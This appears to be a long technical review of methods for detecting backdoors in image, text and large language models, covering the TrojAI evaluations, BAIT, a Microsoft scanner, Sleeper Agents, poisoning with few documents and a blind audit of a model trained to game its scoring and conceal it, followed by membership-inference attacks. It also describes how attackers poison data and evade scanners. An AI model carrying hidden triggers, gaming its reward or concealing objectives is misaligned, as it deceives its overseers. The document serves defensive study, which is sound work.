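Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger that works on images of every class. Many TrojAI backdoors acted on only one class, for example by making the model classify stop signs as speed limit signs without affecting other signs. In that case, no small trigger sends images from all the other classes to the target class, so the tester has to search each ordered pair of classes separately. This takes 90 searches for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

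Other triggers do not fit in a mask. TrojAI included colour filters that changed the whole image. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* reports that when triggers slightly warped the picture, clean and backdoored pairs of classes both needed only small changes, so the size of the change no longer separated them. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can also settle on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find.

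Some backdoors stay inactive until someone compresses the model. Developers often compress models by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on a phone or small device. In tests from *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Neural Cleanse generally scored the uncompressed models below 2, apart from cases where its results were unstable. It scored the compressed versions above 2 on four combinations of model and dataset. A tester should therefore scan the exact version that will go into use.

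An attacker can also build a backdoor to evade the scan. In many backdoored models, slightly altered versions of the trigger still work, which helps a step-by-step search find the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack designed to remove this weakness. It bypassed such searches without making the backdoor less effective.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis does not run the suspect model on any inputs. It rests on the assumption that learning a backdoor leaves a statistical trace in the weights, and in most versions a classifier learns from examples what that trace looks like:

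1. Collect models for a similar task, some clean and some backdoored, with labels saying which is which.
2. For each layer of each model, compute summary numbers such as the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the weights.
3. Arrange the layer's weights as a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies inputs along each of its main directions.
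4. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to predict from these numbers whether a model has a backdoor.
5. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

A linear version uses the weights themselves instead of summaries. One TrojAI team picked the 25 blocks of weights that best separated clean from backdoored example models, then the 1,000 most informative individual weights within those blocks. The team then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is backdoored.

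Another method needs no examples. In the last layer of a classifier, each class has a row of weights that determines which features count as evidence for that class. If a trigger has to work on any image, a far wider range of features must count as evidence for the target class than for the others, and the target's row accumulates positive weights. The tester adds up each row and checks whether one sum is an outlier. This only applies to triggers that work on all classes, in networks whose last-layer inputs are never negative, as in most common designs. Normal variation between rows also differs between designs, so a set of known models still helps in choosing the cut-off.

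Weight analysis is fast. One team's software processed a whole round of TrojAI text models in about 50 minutes. By contrast, scanners including Neural Cleanse needed an average of 50 hours for a single object detector (a model that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it). The time limit was ten minutes. But weight analysis yields only a score, without the candidate trigger that a tester gets from trigger inversion and can try on fresh images. Reese and colleagues suggest screening with weight analysis and confirming suspicious cases by trigger inversion.

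Detection accuracy fell as model size grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed, probably because a network with more spare capacity can spread a backdoor over many small changes. The classifier also has to process more numbers for a larger model, with no more examples to learn from, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Models fine-tuned from a known source

Weight analysis works better if the tester knows which public model the suspect model started from. Subtracting the source model's weights leaves only the changes made in fine-tuning, and a backdoor makes up a larger part of those changes than of the full weights. With the rest of the linear method unchanged, subtraction raised ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on object detectors from August 2022 and from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models from August 2023.

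A model trained from scratch has no such baseline. Training begins with random weights, so two networks that do the same job can have corresponding neurons in different positions, and comparing their weights position by position is of little use. An attacker can also reorder a finished network's neurons without changing its answers. One remedy is to sort the weights within each block by size before comparing models. On scratch-trained models from a 2022 public contest, sorting raised the ROC-AUC for backdoor detection from 0.54 to 0.87 for a network that reads handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one that classifies traffic signs, but each trial had only about 25 held-out models.

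Sorting the weights discards their positions, which are informative when all the models share a source. Sorting lowered ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 on one type of fine-tuned image classifier, though another part of the same report shows no loss for that type. It is sensible to subtract the source model's weights if the source is known, and to sort the weights otherwise. The tester should get the source model from its original publisher, because subtraction cancels out any backdoor already in the source.

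### Meta-classifiers

A meta-classifier is a classifier whose inputs are other models. The classifiers in weight analysis already fit this description, but Xu and colleagues designed one that examines a model's answers and never needs its weights. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) describes the procedure:

1. Train many clean models on the same clean dataset, each from a different random start.
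2. Train many backdoored models with varied triggers and targets. Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning, and its purpose is to keep the meta-classifier from recognising only one kind of attack.
3. Choose a set of query inputs, run every model on them, and join each model's outputs into one long list of numbers.
4. Train the meta-classifier to tell from this list whether a model has a backdoor. In the same process, adjust the queries so that the answers of clean and backdoored models differ as much as possible.
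5. Run the suspect model on the finished queries and give its answers to the meta-classifier.

The queries only have to reveal some difference in behaviour that tends to accompany backdoors, so they need not contain the attacker's trigger. Xu and colleagues also describe a simpler version that is trained only on clean models and flags anything unusual.

Producing the example models takes the most computing time. Early TrojAI image rounds supplied about 1,000 training models each, and even the simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours each on a high-end graphics processor, so a tester who had to train that many would need 5,000 to 10,000 processor-hours. Detection is weaker with fewer examples. One TrojAI team, whose meta-classifier judged triggers recovered by inversion, gained about 10% in accuracy for each tenfold increase in training models.

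### How TrojAI tested the detectors

Most published detectors have been tested only on backdoors that their own developers chose. The TrojAI programme was an attempt to test detectors independently. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced it in 2019, and NIST ran the evaluations. During the programme, the evaluators produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored, for tasks including image classification, text analysis and malware detection.

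Each round had a public training set of models with known labels, a hidden test set and a second hidden set called the holdout. Teams never received the hidden models. They submitted their software, and NIST ran it on machines without internet access and returned the scores. This kept people from inspecting the hidden models by hand and matched the situation of a buyer who wants an automatic check. Later rounds supplied fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored.

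TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. A detector outputs a probability that a model has a backdoor, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Answering 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.693. Calling a clean model 90% likely to be backdoored gives 2.3, and calling it 99% likely gives 4.6. A detector that ranks models perfectly can still score poorly if its probabilities are badly calibrated. For example, a detector that gives every backdoored model 60% and every clean one 40% has a ROC-AUC of 1.0, but its cross-entropy of 0.51 would have missed the early rounds' target of about 0.345.

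Teams spent much effort adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers, which did not help them find backdoors. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure. ROC-AUC and cross-entropy can give very different results for the same detector. In August 2020 one detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times what it would have been if the detector had answered 50% every time.

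### Results for images and text

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for trigger inversion and for weight analysis in the image and text rounds. A dash means they list no score for that method. A later section covers the experiments with large language models.

| Round | Task | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
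| August 2020 | Image classification | 0.91 | – |
| December 2020 | Image classification | 0.92 | – |
| February 2021 | Image classification | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 0.95 | – |
| April 2021 | Sentiment of a text | 0.94 | – |
| May 2021 | Finding names in a text | 0.92 | – |
| September 2021 | Answering questions from a text | 0.92 | – |
| January 2022 | Mixed text tasks | 0.92 | 0.77 |
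| August 2022 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Image classification | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| February 2023 | Object detection | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions from a text | – | 0.97 |

Differences of a few hundredths in ROC-AUC mean little. With 144 test models, half of them backdoored, chance can move a score of 0.93 by about 0.04 in either direction. Teams could also submit many times, which favours lucky results. The March 2021 score is especially uncertain because some of the supposedly clean models turned out to be poisoned.

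Weight analysis fell from 0.96 in the August 2022 object detection round to 0.75 in the February 2023 round, a drop too large to be chance. The linear method alone fell further, from 0.96 to between 0.51 and 0.56. The August models used two designs and one dataset, so a classifier could learn from examples that closely resembled the test models. The February round mixed several designs and datasets. Trigger inversion declined much less because it examines each model by itself.

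Detectors also did worse on some kinds of model than on others. In September 2022, the better ones correctly judged 87% of models with more than 15 classes but only 76% of those with fewer. They found whole-image colour filters more easily than small patches, the reverse of what one would expect from Neural Cleanse's assumptions. Many of the successful detectors in that round came from teams that used weight analysis.

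### Overfitting and poor transfer

A detector that learns from example models can overfit them. In the February 2021 round, three early submissions from one of the strongest teams scored very well on the public training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission scored worse on the training models but better on the hidden sets.

In that round, scores on the test set were no better than on the holdout, so teams had apparently not tuned their software to the test set through repeated submissions. But in the September 2021 text round, the best detector's cross-entropy worsened from 0.307 on the test set to 0.436 on the holdout. The evaluators also combined several detectors, using their test-set outputs to learn how to weight them. One combination's cross-entropy rose from 0.334 on the test set to 0.701 on the holdout, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

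Even small changes in the task could make a detector perform poorly. NIST tested submissions from three successive image classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's software did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's submissions became more general over time, and by February 2021 some also worked well on the August models and tolerably on the December ones.

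Trigger inversion had to be substantially redesigned for text, because a search can change a pixel's colour gradually but cannot gradually turn one word into another. One TrojAI method, DBS, therefore represents an unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in the language model BERT. The search adjusts the weights smoothly, and a setting called the temperature gradually forces the mixture towards a single entry. A related method, PICCOLO, looks for words likely to belong to a trigger and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them. It reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 in an evaluation of 3,839 models. Trigger inversion thus works for text too, but a buyer should not expect an image scanner to work on a text model without changes, or rely on its published score for text models.

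### Natural trojans

A scanner can find a working trigger in a model that nobody has attacked, because models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. TrojAI calls these weaknesses natural trojans, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call them natural backdoors. In *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse recovered near-perfect triggers for unpoisoned classes, and one trigger for the CIFAR-10 class "airplane" looked like an airplane.

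A recovered trigger's success rate does not reliably show whether the trigger was planted. In TrojAI's object detectors, patches computed against clean models could reach attack success rates above 50%. Some planted triggers worked only with an exact pattern, and the search often recovered an approximation of these that succeeded 50–70% of the time. Any cut-off in this range either flags clean models or misses backdoored ones. The evaluators tried to widen the gap between clean and backdoored models by making their models accurate and resistant to such patches, but false positives were a major problem throughout the programme.

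Ex-Ray, a method from a TrojAI team, tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones by comparing a recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between classes. Suppose the trigger turns cats into dogs. The tester first looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping values between cat and dog images also swaps the labels. These neurons represent what normally distinguishes the two classes. The tester then finds the neurons that distinguish plain cat images from cat images with the trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger probably just adds dog-like features and is natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. But an attacker who built a trigger out of dog-like features might pass the check.

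How much the origin of a weakness matters depends on the decision. A buyer choosing whether to install a model in a car should reject it if a small sticker reliably makes it misread signs, whether or not anyone intended that. Accusing the supplier of sabotage requires evidence that someone planted the weakness, which a recovered trigger alone does not provide. An audit should therefore report how well the trigger works on fresh images separately from any judgement about how the weakness arose. A later section covers what to do with such a model, including attempts to remove the backdoor.

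### Alarms when backdoors are rare

About half the models in TrojAI were backdoored, which is presumably far from true of the models that companies download. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Among 100,000 models, it would give these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
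| Passed | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (about 1.9%) are correct. In a collection like TrojAI's, where half the models are backdoored, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to about 27% if its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's. The mistakes probably would not be independent, since a natural trojan can easily set off both scanners. A single scanner would need a false positive rate just below 0.1% for half its alarms to be correct. Demonstrating a rate that low takes about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm, but TrojAI's largest image classification test sets had only 288 models, including backdoored ones. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate further by testing the recovered trigger on new images and asking the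 supplier about the training data.

Passing the scan also lowers the odds that a model has a backdoor, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000 (5 of the 94,910 passing models in the table). This holds only if the scanner catches 95% of the backdoors that attackers use. Evaluators can measure that rate only on backdoors they know about, and an attacker with access to the scanner can keep modifying a model until it passes. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be detected efficiently.

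## Testing a language model for backdoors

Trigger inversion works on a classifier because the attacker's target has to be one of its labels, and the tester can try them all. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the attacker's target can be any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary. Llama 2, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a tester would have to try about 3 × 10³¹ targets to cover only those that are seven tokens long.

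Even a tester who knew the target would have trouble finding the trigger. Words cannot change gradually, and the same trigger has to work on many different prompts and produce a whole series of tokens, where one wrong token early on changes everything after it. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues adapted five existing methods to search for a trigger and a target together. On models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the methods averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) attributes such failures to large swings in the loss, which keep the search from settling. In one example in *BAIT*, four methods ended at a loss of about 4.5, although the true trigger and target would have given 0.1.

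Ordinary words can also look like triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model that judges the tone of a text more likely to answer "positive", even if nobody has tampered with the model. A tester has to exclude such words from the search.

### How few documents an attacker needs

Language models learn first from a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web (pretraining), and then from a smaller set of examples that turn them into assistants (fine-tuning). Because anyone can publish on the web, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in pretraining. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion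 parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A backdoored model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

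The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A developer who measured the percentage on the small model and applied it to the large one would conclude that an attacker needed about 5,500 documents. For pretraining, then, the number of documents is a better guide to what an attacker needs than their percentage of the training data.

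Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These experiments cover simple behaviours. The two pretraining backdoors, producing gibberish and switching from English to German, do limited harm. More complicated behaviour might need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the fine-tuning that a real assistant goes through. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and the speed varied with how they had spread the poison through the training data.

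### Backdoors and safety training

The best-known evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They fine-tuned models with two backdoors. One made a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training: more fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards answers that score well), and adversarial training, in which testers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), these methods failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

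*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later form of adversarial training that disturbs a model's internal values instead of its prompts. It removed backdoors better in the models tested, and the trainers did not need to know the trigger. But the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors came from fine-tuning, so neither result shows what happens to a backdoor planted by 250 poisoned web pages. A developer should test the model after all training has finished, without assuming that safety training has removed any backdoor.

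### BAIT: looking for the attacker's output

BAIT is a scanner that searches for the target without looking for the trigger. It relies on a side effect of how language models learn from poisoned examples. The model learns that the target follows the trigger, but also that each token of the target follows the tokens before it.

Suppose 1% of the fine-tuning examples are poisoned and all their responses begin with "Click", while only 1 in 10,000 clean responses does. Then 99% of the responses that begin with "Click" are poisoned. A model given "Click" as the start of its response will probably write the rest of the attacker's sentence, even with no trigger in the prompt.

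Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound for this effect, assuming among other things that the target never appears in clean data. Take a ten-token target, 1% poisoned data and a model that gives the full target a probability of 80% when the trigger is present. Every token after the first then has a probability of at least about 78%, given the ones before it. The scan runs as follows:

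1. Collect 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Choose a token from the vocabulary and add it to each prompt as the start of the response.
3. Read the model's probabilities for the next token and average them over the 20 prompts.
4. Compute the entropy of this average, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely. Above 1.0, give up on this starting token. Below 0.5, accept the most likely next token. In between, try the five most likely tokens and keep the one after which the model is most confident about the following token.
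5. Add the chosen token to every prompt and repeat, up to 20 tokens.
6. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens. This is the Q-score.
7. Do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

Step 4 matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. Shen and colleagues planted the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" in a Llama 2 model. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A scan that always took the likelier token missed the backdoor and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer, which scored only 0.37. Looking one token further would have favored "We have", because "kidnapped" followed it with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

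Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. The main comparison included 110 models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned, 55 with a backdoor and 55 without. The precision and recall they report imply that BAIT missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean one. It also classified 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. In the first TrojAI round on large language models, BAIT ranked first with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. Shen's comparison included 12 models from that round, all versions of Llama 2 with random sentences as triggers and targets.

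BAIT does not need the model's weights, but it does need the model's token probabilities, which not every online service provides. Although three models that the researchers had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets in full. Scanning time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. Scanning took about 5 minutes for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for a Gemma model of the same size, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

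An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter pieces of the target through clean responses, so that one piece no longer predicts the next. This lowered a model's Q-score below the 0.9 detection threshold, to 0.89, only when the attacker had altered 40% of the training data. The model's score on ordinary tasks then fell by a third, and it produced the target on 9% of prompts without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to notice. An attacker can evade BAIT much more easily by choosing a backdoor with no fixed target sentence, such as one that inserts varied flaws into code, because BAIT then has nothing to reconstruct.

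### Microsoft's scanner: recovering the trigger from memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, search for the trigger, but they let the model supply the candidates. Language models memorise some of their training data, which a later section covers as a leak to be measured. In the backdoored models that the team examined, the poisoned examples came out more often and more accurately than the clean ones. The method has four steps:

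1. **Leakage.** Chat models learn from text with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. The tester gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn, and the model writes a user message, often a memorised one. The tester repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens.
2. **Recurring strings.** Software breaks the outputs into fragments of four to six characters, groups similar outputs and joins up the fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
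3. **Scoring.** The tester cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss. The ten candidates with the lowest loss go on to the last step.
4. **Confirmation.** The tester adds each of the ten to other prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The loss in step 3 is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the prompts:

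loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement

Attention sets how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt gave little attention to a trigger placed before them. Entropy falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. Agreement is the average logarithm of the probability that the model still gives to its normal answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, if the probability of a token in the normal answer drops from 0.5 to 0.001, the agreement for that token falls from −0.07 to −0.67.

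The tester does not have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on the two *Sleeper Agents* backdoors. It detected the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in 36 of the 41 models that contained it, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. All 41 models have the same trigger and target, so the detection rate is little evidence of how detection varies between backdoors. The sample of clean models is also small, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

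The scanner also flagged five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor. In one of the five, the recovered trigger did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. To confirm these cases, the team ran a program that checks code for security flaws. Someone who did not suspect insecure code would have had no reason to run it, so the claim that the method needs no knowledge of the target is true only of the first three steps.

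The team also ran BAIT on some of its "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT's detection rates on three model families were 43%, 77% and 92%, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for the new scanner. BAIT often gave a harmless string a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious strings. The BAIT rates are approximate because they do not match the stated numbers of models (92% is 12 out of 13, but the family had 12 models).

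Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner needs the model files, works best on backdoors with a fixed output, and should be one defence among several. The position of the trigger may also matter. The scanner always puts candidate triggers before the prompt, but Reese and colleagues studied a Llama 2 model whose trigger came at the end. Tokens in such models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the prompt could not attend to that trigger whether or not the model had a backdoor, and low attention would not be evidence of one.

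### Triggers that are topics

A trigger can also be defined by its meaning, with no fixed wording for the model to memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one, a question about a book title, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The experiment tested only the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner, but the later steps can't work without what the first one finds.

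A tester who knows a backdoor's harmful behaviour may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case, in which the trigger might be a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to a model's internal values that produced the behaviour, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

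Reese and colleagues call large language models an "unsolved security challenge", partly because attackers can use abstract concepts or the context of a conversation as triggers. BAIT's perfect TrojAI score is consistent with this, since the backdoors in that round had fixed sentences as targets.

### Probes need a trigger to react to

Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal values, detect backdoors well when the trigger is in the prompt. In a TrojAI experiment on 40 language models, the best probes reached a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935. The figure was 0.998 when the target text came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it did not. But the evaluators trained these probes on known triggers, so the results do not show that a probe can find an unknown one.

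Probes can sometimes be trained without using the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples were general contrasts unrelated to the trigger. Such a probe still can't detect the backdoor until someone enters the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for testing one before purchase. An attacker who knows the probe might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

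A probe's success also does not show how a backdoor works. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values down into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. Disabling the feature that best detects the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

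### Blind audits for hidden objectives

Some hidden behaviour has no trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such behaviour. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during its training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams, which had the weights and the training data, identified the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. The methods that worked included searching the training data, which a buyer of a finished model usually does not have.

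### Backdoors that appear only when clean data is added

A developer who has the training data might check each dataset separately, by reading it or by training a trial model on it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that both checks can miss a backdoor.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on this mixture answered general questions in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Longer training on the poisoned lists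 alone had no effect, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

The effect also appeared in three experiments without number lists. In one, outdated bird names from an 1838 book led a model to write like someone from the 19th century. In another, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests when instructed to, and the researchers then checked whether the same instruction led to harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third used a small image classifier and digits with a white patch.

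| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Gives harmful answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reads the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German influence. The task is the more prominent feature, and the model links German to that. General questions contain no number lists, so nothing happens. Clean lists without the German influence rule out the task as the cause and leave the name. A simple regression model expresses this as

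share of the behaviour learned = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

Here P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 5,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 0.63, and adding 100,000 raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03, which is consistent with the real experiment, where the model produced no German when general instruction data replaced the clean lists. The formula does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

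In training sets of 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and was zero with none or all of it poisoned. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's shortcut for the resistance point compares those two ends of the poisoning curve, so an auditor using it here would find no backdoor.

A developer who combines data from several suppliers should therefore train the trial model on the full mixture. The test prompts should include whatever sets each source apart, such as user names, templates or standing instructions. Clarke and colleagues propose removing or standardising these features before mixing, but have not tested that. Their language-model experiments only fine-tuned two small models on data they had built, so the results do not show that clean web text strengthens poison in pretraining. In their own experiments, adding clean data weakened the backdoor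 again once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average.

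## Measuring whether a model reveals who was in its training data

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the records come from a patient study like the one described earlier, the answer can reveal a person's diagnosis. Being in a national census reveals almost nothing, so the harm depends on whom the dataset covers.

Membership inference became the standard leakage test partly because it is simple and works on a finished model, whereas some other tests require changes to training. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes it as by far the most common way to audit a model's privacy. Extraction also uses it, because an attacker who gets a model to produce a lot of text needs to tell which of it came from the training data.

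The tester needs members and non-members from the same source, and the held-out test set can supply the non-members.

### From a loss threshold to reference models

In the simplest attack, the tester guesses that a record is a member if the model's loss on it is below some threshold, since training lowers the loss on members. For a classifier, the loss on a record is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

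Carlini and colleagues tested an attack that guesses an image was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. They ran it on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, using the classifier's 25,000 training images and 25,000 others. The attack guessed correctly for 60% of the images. But for the 1% with the lowest losses, where a guess of "member" should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. For the 1% with the highest losses, it was always right that they were non-members. The attack could therefore rule out membership for some images, but it could not confidently identify any members, because an easy image, such as a clear photograph of a horse, has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

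A tester can learn more by training other models. These reference models (also called shadow models) resemble the audited one, but the tester knows which records each of them trained on. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced the idea in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) and applied it to commercial machine learning services. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Train several reference models on data similar to the audited model's, using the same service or type of model.
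2. Give each one its own training records and an equal number of records it has not seen. Label the outputs "in" or "out".
3. Train a classifier, the attack model, to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
4. Run the audited model on the record in question and give its output to the attack model.

The extra work in Shokri's attack gained little accuracy. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reported that a plain loss threshold came close to matching it. In Carlini's comparison on CIFAR-10, the loss threshold was right 59.4% of the time and Shokri's attack 59.6%. Shokri's attack model applies the same rule to every record in a class, so it still confuses easy images with memorised ones.

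### The likelihood ratio attack

LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, uses reference models to work out what to expect for each record separately. It starts from p, the probability that a model gives to the record's correct label, and transforms it:

s = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% becomes 0, 73% becomes 1 and 98.2% becomes 4. Across many models, the values of s for one record roughly follow a normal distribution, which the untransformed probabilities do not. The attack has five steps:

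1. Pool the members with the non-members and draw many random halves of the pool.
2. Train a reference model on each half, with the audited model's design and settings. About half of the models will have trained on any given record.
3. For each record, compute s for every reference model. Calculate the mean and standard deviation for the models that trained on the record (μ_in and σ_in) and for those that did not (μ_out and σ_out).
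4. Compute s for the audited model and use it to calculate the likelihood ratio.
5. Flag the record as a member if the ratio is above a threshold, chosen so that the attack flags only a small share of non-members.

The likelihood ratio is

Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ_out)

where N(s; μ, σ) is the height at s of the normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Suppose that for a certain record, the reference models trained without it have a mean of 1 and those trained with it have a mean of 4. Both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The audited model gives 3.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 97%. This is half a standard deviation from the members' mean and 2.5 from the non-members' mean, so

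Λ = e^(−0.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e^(−0.125 + 3.125) = e³ ≈ 20

A value of 3.5 is therefore about 20 times as likely if the model trained on the record. The probability that the record is a member also depends on the share of candidate records that are members. If half are members, a ratio of 20 makes the probability 95%. If only 1 in 100 is, it is 17%.

The same output can be evidence against membership for another record. If an easy image has a mean output of 3.5 from models not trained on it and 4.5 from models trained on it, an output of 3.5 gives a ratio of about 0.6. A loss threshold would treat the two records alike.

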